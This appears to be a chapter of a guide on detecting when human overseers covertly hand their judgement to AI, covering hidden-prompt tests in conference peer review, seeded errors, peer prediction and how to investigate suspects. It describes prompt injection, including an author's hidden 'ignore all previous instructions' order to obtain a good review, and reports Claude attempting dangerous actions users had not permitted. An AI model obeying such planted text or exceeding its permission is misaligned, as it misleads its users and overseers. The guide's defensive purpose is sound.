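Rao and colleagues avoid this by first counting how often a listed citation appears at the start of a review, without checking which citation belongs to which paper. Dividing the count by 109,989 gives an upper limit on the chance of any false accusation. If ten reviews out of 10,000 begin with a listed citation, the limit is 10/109,989, or less than 0.01%. If the limit is too high, the organiser sets aside the reviews or citations that add most to the count until the limit is low enough.

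In trials with four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hidden citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. When Rao and colleagues ran the test on more than 10,000 real reviews of papers without hidden instructions, it flagged none.

### What happened at ICML 2026

The organisers of ICML used a version of this test on a large scale in 2026, when some reviewers were banned from using LLMs and others could use them for limited purposes. Agarwal and colleagues report that the organisers picked two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. They added hidden text instructing any LLM to include both phrases in its review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

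Requiring two phrases makes a coincidence extremely unlikely. The dictionary contains about 14.5 billion possible pairs. Suppose that an honest review happens to include eight of its phrases, which make 28 pairs. Across roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance that even one contains its assigned pair is at most

53,000 × 28 / 14.5 billion ≈ 0.0001

The figure of eight is invented, but the result agrees with the organisers' calculation of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single false match in the entire conference. By contrast, an excellent detector that wrongly flagged one human review in 10,000 would still lead to about five false accusations among 53,000 human reviews.

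The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use an LLM. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to reciprocal reviewers, who review other people's work as a condition of submitting their own. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted all of their reviews.

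The two versions of the organisers' announcement give different figures for how many people lost papers. In the original, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. A correction on 26 March lowered this to 398, because the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions. The corrected figure is right, since it fits the original total (398 + 108 = 506) and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, which appeared in September, also gives 398. There were more papers than people, presumably because some people were the designated reviewer for several submissions.

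Reviewers wrote about five reviews each, but only a tenth of those caught had more than half of their reviews flagged. If the others had copied every review from an LLM that obeyed 80% of the time, the test would have flagged most of their reviews, so they probably copied reviews for only some papers.

### Why 795 is a minimum

The 795 flagged reviews don't include those for which the LLM ignored the hidden text. If LLMs followed it 80% of the time, reviewers produced about 795 / 0.8 ≈ 990 reviews in this way. If LLMs followed it 95% of the time, the total is about 840. Both estimates leave out reviewers who used an LLM in ways that would not carry the phrases into the review, and the anonymous survey after the conference suggests that many did.

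The test detects only a narrow range of LLM use. Among reviewers who were allowed limited use, 91.5% said in the survey that they had used an LLM, but the test flagged only about 2.9% of their reviews. Much of this difference is as it should be, because someone who asks an LLM to explain a theorem will not normally copy the answer into the review. But some reviewers also broke the rules by letting an LLM draft part of a review, and the test probably missed many of them.

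A flag proves that an LLM processed the file and that its output ended up in the review, but not that the LLM made the judgement. A reviewer might have attached the paper while asking for help with wording, and the LLM might have added the phrases to an otherwise human review. Agarwal and colleagues said that they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews. Such judgements were unnecessary under a complete ban, because any LLM use broke the rule. The organisers took no action over flags under the more permissive policy.

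### The dispute over hidden prompts

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions into papers in 2026, and several of its reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who wrote that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the bigger problems. She thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

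Nihar Shah, who helped to invent the test and led its use at ICML, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and had caught hundreds of people. Shah said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without effort. Shah has an interest in the method's success. In the anonymous survey, several people praised the test but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Criminals also hide instructions in documents to manipulate AI systems, so developers have good reason to make their models ignore such text, and the better they succeed, the less the test will catch.

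The charge of deception against ICML is weaker than it sounds, because its reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban and the use of hidden text was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Reviewers who read the paper and wrote their own review were safe. The hidden text mainly caused problems for people who found it and misunderstood it. Auer at first rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. He suspects that other reviewers have made the same mistake without correcting it. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers.

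Auer's suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions for LLMs in their papers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes a draft paper in which someone had hidden an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a good review, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph around it. A journal has retracted another paper over a hidden prompt. A reviewer who gives such a paper to an LLM may submit the verdict the author asked for. The same could happen with a contract, an insurance claim or a supplier's report, since their writers also care about the result.

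The objection about overload is harder to answer. Many of the ICML reviewers who broke the rules blamed their workload, which a test does not reduce. Testing may even add to it, since ICML had to find replacements for some of the reviews it deleted. Overload explains why someone hands a review to an LLM, but it doesn't make the review more useful to the author waiting for it. A conference can both reduce the workload and run the test.

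Atito also found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. According to The Transmitter, NeurIPS used its prompts to request ordinary phrases such as "The claims of the paper". If the phrases were the same in every paper, the guarantee against false accusations would not apply, because it depends on choosing phrases at random from a long list. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the test less effective. An organiser can keep the phrases secret and still publish the size of the list, how it chose from the list and the chance of a false match.

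### Using these methods outside peer review

The hidden-instruction test can also work on other documents. Rao and colleagues tried it on applications to the US National Science Foundation, and up to 89% of the AI reviews contained the phrase that the hidden instruction asked for. The test requires that the organisation control the document the overseer receives, and that the overseer write enough for an unusual phrase to fit in naturally.

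An official who writes a page of reasons for each benefit decision meets both conditions. The organisation should put the hidden text only in the copy it sends to the official and keep it out of the claimant's permanent file, because an approved AI tool that later summarises the file might also follow the instruction. It should also try the test on the AI tools its staff are likely to use, and repeat it when those tools change, because the results at ICML are weak evidence of how next year's models will behave.

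Neither method works well on the safety rater from the earlier scoring example, who writes two sentences about each chatbot answer. Two sentences give a detector very little text to analyze, and an invented citation would look absurd in them. Combining a month of the rater's comments would give the detector more text, but if the rater's own style resembles an LLM's, a longer sample will not stop the detector from mistaking the rater's writing for an LLM's.

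## How to test overseers who only approve, label or score

An organisation can test overseers who write little or nothing by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items. The share an overseer finds is their catch rate. Seeding is good at exposing people who approve without looking. But an overseer who passes everything to a capable AI may also have a high catch rate, so detecting delegation takes a different kind of test.

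### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind before it made automated checking the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

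The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. Part of the fall may also be a selection effect, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

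The experiment planted only one error per person, so it measured the group's catch rate but could not show how reliable any individual was. Any of the 143 may have been careful or just lucky. The group's rate is enough for many purposes, and it is easy to measure. An organisation with 100 overseers could plant one error with each of them and learn the team's overall catch rate to within about eight percentage points.

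### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded errors to test individual screeners. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that nobody could measure a screener's skill from the real ones. Threat image projection therefore adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

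Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who did better on the fake images also did better on the covert tests, with the odds of finding a real item nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

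However, the fake images were easier to find, so a screener who finds 90% of them will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

Seeds also become less useful over time. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or came to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to distinguish between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, where 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, took 93 images per screener at first and 189 by the end. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%.

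Seeding can also improve the checking that it measures. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and with fake weapons added, screeners see weapons more often. The immediate feedback may keep them motivated.

The timing of planted errors also matters. The EU lets screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study in which busy screeners' catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. An organisation that plants all its errors early in the morning will overestimate how well its staff check in the afternoon.

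### Trained squirrels in police reports

Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, uses AI to turn an officer's body camera audio into a draft report, which the officer must check. A police force can turn on a setting that plants obvious errors in each draft, and the officer cannot submit the report without removing them all. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives examples, including a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool.

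Few police forces seem to want planted errors in their draft reports. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as admitting that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that six deputies at a Utah sheriff's office tried Draft One for 90 days with the setting turned on. The planted errors forced them to read each draft properly, which made the time savings less impressive, and the office decided not to buy the product. Police in nearby Heber City had the setting turned off, and their chief had not known it existed.

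The sheriff's office had a sound reason to reject Draft One, because it considered the setting essential. Its experience suggests that an AI tool may save time partly because people don't read what it writes. An organisation can measure this effect by comparing the time saved with and without seeded errors.

A squirrel is still a poor test of careful reading, because someone skimming the page would notice it but miss a wrong street name. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. They were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Seeds should therefore resemble the mistakes the system makes. The study also suggests that not every missed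 seed is due to laziness, since overseers can check the work and still miss the defect.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that an organisation wants to distinguish an overseer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 14%, which is about the rate in Anthropic's experiment. It plants ten errors and sets the pass mark at five. If an overseer's catch rate is p, the chance that they catch exactly k of the ten is

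C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k seeds from ten. Adding the chances for five or more catches gives the chance of passing:

| Catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 89% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 14% | 0.7% |

The test wrongly fails 0.6% of overseers who catch 80% of seeds and wrongly passes 0.7% of those who catch 14%. If 1% of items are seeds, the test takes 1,000 items. The safety rater in the earlier example, whose quota is 120 answers a day, would finish in just over eight days. An auditor who signs 500 steps a year would need two years.

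Ten seeds are too few to detect moderate carelessness, because someone who catches only 60% of errors will usually pass. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one with the same confidence takes about 110 seeds, or 11,000 items at the same seeding rate. Airports can use that many seeds because their screeners inspect so many bags. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues encountered 345 fake threats every six months. Even so, by the last six months none had encountered enough to reach a reliability of 0.9, the level ideally required when a score has consequences for the person scored.

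An organisation that tests many overseers should expect some to fail by chance. Among 500 who each catch 80% of errors, about three will fail. A second round with ten new seeded errors solves most of this problem, because the chance of such an overseer failing both rounds is only about four in 100,000.

An overseer who rejects everything catches every seed, so the test must also count how often people reject items known to be good. The organisation must withdraw the seeds before they do harm. If an official approves an invented benefit claim, for example, nobody should receive the money. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, found that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass Axon's safeguard against submitting unread reports.

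### Why an overseer who relays a good AI passes

The 89% in the table is the automated check's catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. An overseer who sent every item to an AI with that catch rate would fail the ten-seed test about once in 4,000 attempts, while a careful person who catches 80% would fail about once in 160. A manager relying on this test would probably conclude that the person who delegated the work was the better overseer.

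Ordinary seeded errors measure how vigilant the checking is, whether a person or a machine does it. They expose an overseer who relays an AI's answers only if the AI is bad at the task, as in the earlier illustration where it missed 90% of errors. They have the same weakness in the police setting, where an officer who does not want to read a draft could paste it into a chatbot and ask it to take out anything absurd.

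Penalizing overseers who fall below the pass mark can encourage delegation. An honest overseer who worries about failing has a good reason to ask an AI, because the AI catches more seeds.

### Errors that people catch and AI misses

To expose a relayer, an organisation needs seeds that people usually catch and current AI usually misses. An overseer who finds the ordinary seeds but misses these is probably passing on an AI's verdict, while a rubber-stamper misses both kinds.

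If people catch 70% of the special seeds and an AI catches 20%, a test with 20 seeds and a pass mark of nine will misclassify either at most 1% of the time. These rates are invented, and an organisation would have to measure the real ones by trying the seeds on people working without AI.

Good candidates depend on information that is not in the file. A benefits official may know that the employer named in a claim closed last year, while a chatbot with only the claim form would find nothing wrong. Other candidates depend on what somebody meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks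 the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not permitted it to overwrite the code's history. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions themselves, so people can catch at least some such errors.

Such seeds are hard to find by accident. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check allowed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these (5%). They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked. The commands that fooled the AI therefore seem to have been harder for people too, although these testers were not paying much attention to either kind.

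The seeds also lose their value quickly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks finding attacks that got past the automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it caught about half of the attacks in a separate set that it had previously missed. An organisation that had taken its seeds from that set would have lost about half of them without being told. Before each round, an organisation should run its seeds through the latest models and discard any that the models catch, though for some tasks this may soon leave none.

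### Looking for a model's mistakes in a person's work

An AI that catches planted errors still makes errors of its own, and an overseer who relays its answers will repeat them. To detect this, an organisation needs many items with known answers, such as old cases that experts have since settled. It then runs a popular model on these items, notes where the model goes wrong, and mixes the items into an overseer's ordinary work.

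Suppose the model errs on 50 of 1,000 items and the overseer has an error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the overseer would repeat about five of the model's mistakes on average. The chance of repeating 15 or more is about 7 in 100,000.

This looks like excellent evidence, but errors are rarely independent, because hard items fool both people and machines. If honest overseers get 30% of the model's 50 mistakes wrong, more than half of them will repeat 15 or more. The true figure may be higher still. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, and putting that into the earlier formula for shared errors gives

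0.05 × 0.10 + 0.41 × √(0.05 × 0.95) × √(0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.032

That is 32 of the 1,000 items, so an honest overseer would repeat about 32 of the model's 50 mistakes. A threshold of 15 would flag nearly every honest overseer. The correlation comes from a task with far more errors, so 32 is only a rough guide, but it shows how wrong it can be to assume that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the model's.

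The threshold should instead come from reviewers known to have worked unaided, for example in a supervised room without phones. They need to review the same items, because another set may be easier. This still gives innocent people limited protection, because even if 30 such reviewers all repeat fewer than 40 of the mistakes, as many as 10% of honest overseers could still reach 40.

It also helps to count the overseer's errors on items that the model got right. The honest overseer in this example makes 68 of these out of about 100 errors, so only about a third of their errors are on items that the model got wrong. A relayer might repeat 45 of the model's mistakes and add only five, so 45 of their 50 errors would be shared with the model. If the items have several possible answers, giving the same wrong answer as the model is stronger evidence of relaying than just being wrong on the same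 item.

The organisation has to guess which model the overseer uses, so the comparison has to cover every model that staff are likely to use. Suppose two models each err on 50 of 1,000 items and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found. The second model will repeat only about 21 of the first model's mistakes, so an overseer relaying the second would appear more independent of the first than an honest person does.

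### Scoring people when nobody knows the answer

Known answers are expensive, and some tasks, such as choosing the better of two chatbot replies, have no official answer. Peer prediction methods instead score people by comparing their answers with those of others who did the same items. Simply rewarding agreement would not work, because two people who copy the same chatbot agree almost perfectly.

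Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with this by counting only the agreement that an AI's answers cannot explain. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The organisation has an AI label the items.
2. It groups the items by the AI's label, for example putting together all the comments that the AI called harmless.
3. Within each group, it measures how often two people agree about the same item.
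4. It subtracts how often their answers match on two different items from the group.

Suppose the AI labelled 100 comments harmless. Two honest raters each think 20 of them are toxic, and 12 of those are the same comments. The raters therefore agree on 84 of the 100 comments (12 toxic and 72 harmless). Their answers on different comments match 68% of the time, because both mostly say "harmless". The score is the difference between the two rates, 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16. A relayer who calls all 100 comments harmless matches an honest rater 80% of the time on both the same comments and different ones, so the relayer's score is zero.

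Honest raters score above zero because they see the same problems in comments that the AI marked as fine. Raters who relay the AI's answers score about zero, but so do those who answer at random, so the method exposes both relayers and rubber-stampers without distinguishing between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels for toxic comments and for preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied an AI, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. When the AI was GPT-4, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. On the chatbot preferences, the figure was 85%, compared with 70% for a similar method that ignored the AI's answers.

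These results are good enough to choose whom to test further but too weak to accuse anyone, because some real workers scored below the average cheater. The method also has three practical requirements:

- The organisation must use the same model as the cheaters. Labels from a different one often left much of the cheaters' agreement unexplained.
- It needs AI labels for enough of the items. Half was usually sufficient, and a fifth was sometimes enough.
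- Several people must judge each item. This is common in paid labelling, but a benefit claim usually has one official.

The method is much less secure against consulters, who form a view and then blend it with an AI's. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that honest work scores best against them only if one sample of the AI's answers accounts for nearly everything its other answers have in common. When they asked the same model repeatedly, its answers still overlapped in ways that one sample did not explain. The models in the tests are also old, and newer ones may match human judgement more closely.

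### Decision times and override rates

Most organisations already have records of how long overseers take and how often they disagree with a machine. Using these records takes much less work than using seeds, but they are easier to misread.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim in a system for rejecting claims in bulk. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so such a short time is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. It is not evidence that the reviewer delegated the work to a chatbot, since pasting in the file would take longer.

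Less extreme review times are ambiguous. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that showed an agent's task requirements and the assumptions it had made. People found errors faster with the screen and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who saw only the shorter times might have concluded that the reviewers had stopped checking. Long times don't prove effort either, because an overseer who passes the work to an AI can leave the file open while doing something else.

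It is more useful to check whether an overseer's review time depends on the item. Reading a 40-page contract should take longer than reading a two-page one, but pasting either into a chatbot takes about the same time. This inference is reasonable but still needs a proper test.

Override rates are just as easy to misread. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers reportedly agree with its score in about 95% of cases. They may be rubber-stamping, but a careful overseer who catches 80% of the errors of a system that is wrong 5% of the time would agree with it about as often, in 96% of cases. Agreement of 95% would be alarming if VioGén were wrong a third of the time, so we can't judge the officers' oversight from that rate without knowing how often the system is wrong.

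One person's override record is also weak evidence of delegation. A careful overseer who overrides 4% of decisions has a 1.7% chance of going 100 decisions without an override, so in a team of 60 such overseers, about one would do so by chance. An overseer who relays an AI's verdicts may also have a normal override rate, because a good AI objects to some decisions too. Comparing a person's override rates on known errors and on sound items is more informative, but it requires seeding the work with known errors.

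Edit records can show how someone changed an AI's draft. In 2025, EFF found that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, kept no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote. Axon's guide now describes a setting, off by default, that keeps the AI's original draft, which a supervisor could compare with the final report. If the two are identical, either the draft needed no corrections or the officer failed to make them. A supervisor would have to check some of the facts against the recording to find out.

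Axon also lets a police force require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. This is a bad substitute for seeds. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can satisfy the rule without checking any facts. An officer who finds nothing wrong with the draft still has to alter it.

### Software that looks for AI tools

An employer can also look for AI on its own computers. Web filters can show that somebody visited a chatbot, but AI agents are harder to detect because a small script that calls a model looks much like any other program using the internet. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows that combines several clues, including which AI services a program contacts and which tools the computer has installed or run.

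Tests of the detector covered 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs, each run five times on one computer. The detector found every agent in most of the runs. It also ignored harmless programs that behaved just like agents but contacted ordinary services. Two simpler rules flagged those programs every time. A single scan had about a one in three chance of spotting an agent that ran intermittently. The detector missed agents that ran very briefly and those that reached a model through an undeclared intermediary.

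This evidence is weaker than employers may think. An overseer can use AI on a phone instead, as several of the Australian infrastructure managers pointed out. And a detector that finds a chatbot on a claims officer's computer cannot show whether the officer used it to judge a claim or correct an email. Canale and Soulis's tool never reads content, which protects employees' privacy but prevents it from distinguishing between these uses. It is most useful in jobs where people have no legitimate reason to use AI.

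### How monitoring can backfire

Watching people more closely does not reliably make them work better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers were slightly more stressed. Workers had more positive attitudes where the monitoring was transparent and less invasive.

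Monitoring can also lead people to break more rules. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel and colleagues told half of about 200 employees that they would be under electronic surveillance during some tasks, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat. The researchers think that monitored people feel less responsible for their actions, and that the effect is weaker when they believe they are being treated fairly. Losing that sense of responsibility would be especially harmful in oversight, because it is much of what the organisation wants from a human overseer.

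Falk and Kosfeld found something similar in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one person chose how much to do for another, who could first impose a minimum. Most did less when the other person imposed one, and many of those who did less took it as a sign of distrust.

None of these studies involved seeded errors. Airport screeners know that fake images measure their performance, and the airports' experience suggests that people can accept such tests. Seeded errors may also be easier to accept than monitoring software because they test the work rather than watch the person. An organisation should probably tell overseers that it plants errors and why, and keep secret only which items are planted.

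Seeding can still fail if an overseer learns what seeds look like, searches for those and ignores everything else. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who meet threats only as fake images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. For this reason, airports also use covert tests with real objects, and an office that plants false claims should occasionally have an expert redo some genuine ones.

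### What to expect from each type of overseer

Combining ordinary seeds with seeds that AI misses comes closest to separating all four types, which no single method does. The table applies when the relayer uses a capable AI and the organisation can test the same one.

| Method | Checker | Consulter | Relayer | Rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seeds | Passes | Usually passes | Passes | Fails |
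| Seeds that AI misses | Passes | May fail | Fails | Fails |
| Shared mistakes | Some of the model's errors, many others | More of the model's errors | Nearly all errors are the model's | Also misses errors that the model catches |
| Peer prediction | High score | Unclear | Near zero | Near zero |
| Decision times | Long enough to read the item | Unclear | Unclear | Often impossibly short |
| Override rate | Depends on the system's error rate | Depends on the system's error rate | Can look normal | Near zero |
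| Software on work devices | No AI tool | AI tool, unless on a private device | AI tool, unless on a private device | No AI tool |

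## What to do when an overseer appears to have used AI

A flagged text or a failed test is a reason to look more closely at an overseer's work, but it doesn't prove that they delegated their judgement. An organisation should respond in this order:

1. Keep the records, before anyone corrects or deletes them.
2. Look for a second kind of evidence, one that wouldn't be wrong for the same reason as the first.
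3. Tell the overseer what the evidence is and hear their account.
4. Ask them to explain some of their judgements aloud.
5. Decide what happened and what the consequences for the overseer should be.
6. Repair the affected work.

If a doubtful decision could soon hurt someone, another person should redo it at once, whatever stage the inquiry has reached.

### Three documented cases

Official documents describe three cases in detail. In all three, people used AI more for drafting than for checking, but a human check also failed.

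*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), from the information commissioner's office in the Australian state of Victoria (OVIC), describes the case closest to undisclosed delegation. The worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which relies on such reports for the worker's own assessment of the risk to a child. The draft praised the parents for providing "age-appropriate toys", but one of the toys was part of the evidence of sexual risk. A team manager approved the report. About a week later, a lawyer in the department noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment. The errors did not change the court's decisions.

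In the second case, Australia's employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that its client had agreed to let it use AI to analyse computer code. Its staff had also used AI to complete citations and shorten a summary of a court case, and the published report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte said in September 2025 that staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. A month later its chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

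In the third case, two US federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025. Judge Neals (2025) wrote to the courts' administrative office that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Judge Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both said an early draft had gone onto the court record without the usual review, but neither explained how. The judges' check therefore seems to have been missed rather than delegated to an AI.

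| | Child protection worker | Deloitte | Neals and Wingate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Giving ChatGPT personal details and the court an inaccurate report | False citations, and not telling the client that AI had caused them | Unauthorised AI use by the intern (Neals), and filing an unreviewed draft (both) |
| Who noticed | A lawyer in the department | An academic, who told a journalist | Lawyers for the defendants |
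| Work redone | The court report, plus a review of 796 other cases | The citations and the case summary | Both rulings |
| Consequences | The worker resigned, and the regulator ordered the department to ban and block AI text tools for child protection staff | Deloitte repaid about A$98,000 | Unspecified action over the intern and the clerk, and stricter rules for reviewing drafts |

Deloitte repaid less than a quarter of its fee. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the partner responsible was also leaving, and the head of the employment department believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output.

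In every case, somebody outside the team discovered the problem by finding an obvious mistake in the work. An organisation should therefore make it easy for the people who receive its decisions to report problems. But these cases are a poor guide to overseers who relay the answers of an AI that is usually right, because their work contains fewer mistakes to notice.

### Keeping the records

An employer can often see that someone visited a chatbot, but not the prompts or replies. This is why OVIC could not check the Victorian worker's prompts. The chatbot account may still hold the full conversation, so the employer should ask the overseer early to keep it and share the relevant parts. The Victorian worker resigned, which limited what the department could learn from them.

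Before making any corrections, the organisation should also copy the item as the overseer received it, every saved version of the decision, and any record of when the overseer opened and edited the file.

Judges Neals and Wingate removed their faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them, although court clerks kept copies. Senator Charles Grassley wanted the originals back on the record to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. An organisation can address both concerns by marking the faulty version as withdrawn and letting the people it affected see it, since they may need it to contest the decision.

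### Combining two kinds of evidence

Suppose 100 of 1,000 overseers delegate their judgement. A detector flags 60% of those who delegate and 10% of those who don't. A second test flags people who spend as long on a two-page file as on a 40-page one, and has the same error rates.

| Evidence | Delegators | Honest overseers | Share who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Detector flag | 60 | 90 | 40% |
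| Detector flag and odd reading times | 36 | 9 | 80% |

Neither signal is strong. Each one is six times as common among delegators as among honest overseers (60% / 10%), so each multiplies the odds of delegation by six:

1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, or four delegators for every honest overseer

Multiplying is valid only if the two signals are independent within each group. That is plausible here, because an honest person whose prose resembles an LLM's has no particular reason to read long files quickly.

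Two detectors trained on similar data don't provide independent evidence, because the same prose style can fool both. Suppose the first detector flags 60 delegators and 90 honest overseers, so a flagged overseer has a 40% chance of having delegated. If the second detector flags 95% of those delegators and 90% of those honest overseers, 57 delegators and 81 honest overseers remain, and the chance rises only to 41%. A manager who treated the detectors as independent would put it at 80%. An organisation can measure how much the detectors' false alarms overlap by counting how often both flag the same text written before ChatGPT was released.

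Signals of different kinds can also share a cause. An overseer who skims every file without using AI may have unusual reading times and miss planted errors. Together, these signals are good evidence that the person did not do the check, but not that an AI did it.

Occasionally the evidence is direct. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), an Argentine appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, found a line in a robbery judgment describing a rewritten section as "ready to copy and paste". A leftover line like this proves without statistics that a chatbot produced some of the text, though the judge might still have weighed the evidence himself. ICLR also required concrete evidence, such as invented references, before rejecting a paper for undisclosed AI use.

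### Hearing the overseer

Even if suspicions are correct 80% of the time, one in five of the people suspected is innocent, so suspicion at that level justifies a conversation but not a dismissal. The overseer should see the evidence and have time to answer it. They may have used AI in a way the rules allow, such as translating their own notes, and the organisation needs to know what they asked the AI to do.

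The Victorian worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering anyone's personal information. OVIC rejected the denial on the balance of probabilities. Names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and colleagues indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them how to use it. The worker had also wanted to save time, and removing every identifying detail and restoring it afterwards would have been slow. OVIC's reasoning is a good model because it drew on evidence beyond the style of the text.

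The organisation should then ask the overseer to explain several past judgements aloud. The overseer should have the original file for each case but not their written reasons. The interviewer could ask which fact decided the case, what the strongest opposing argument was, and what would have changed the overseer's mind. The interviewer should choose the cases and not reveal them beforehand, so that the overseer can't prepare by studying the AI's answer.

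People forget old cases, so the interviewer should also ask a few colleagues who are not under suspicion the same questions about cases of the same age. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which person is the suspect should judge the answers. Nervousness or speaking in a second language can make an honest explanation sound poor, so it helps to score the content rather than the fluency.

The error rates of such interviews are unknown. If 70% of delegators and 10% of honest overseers failed, a failure would raise the 80% probability in the example to about 97%, and a pass would lower it to 57%. Rubber-stampers would also fail, because they don't know the case either. Many consulters would pass.

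### Deciding what happened

The person who decides the case should not be the one who raised the suspicion or the manager who signed off the work. Australia's finance department asked Deloitte how independent its investigators were of the project team, a sensible question in any such inquiry.

Using AI, letting it make the judgement and lying about it afterwards are separate faults, and whoever decides the case should state which of them the evidence supports. They should also consider whether the overseer knew the rule. Judge Neals's ban on AI in his chambers was only spoken until this case, and the Victorian department had no specific rules on chatbots when the worker used one.

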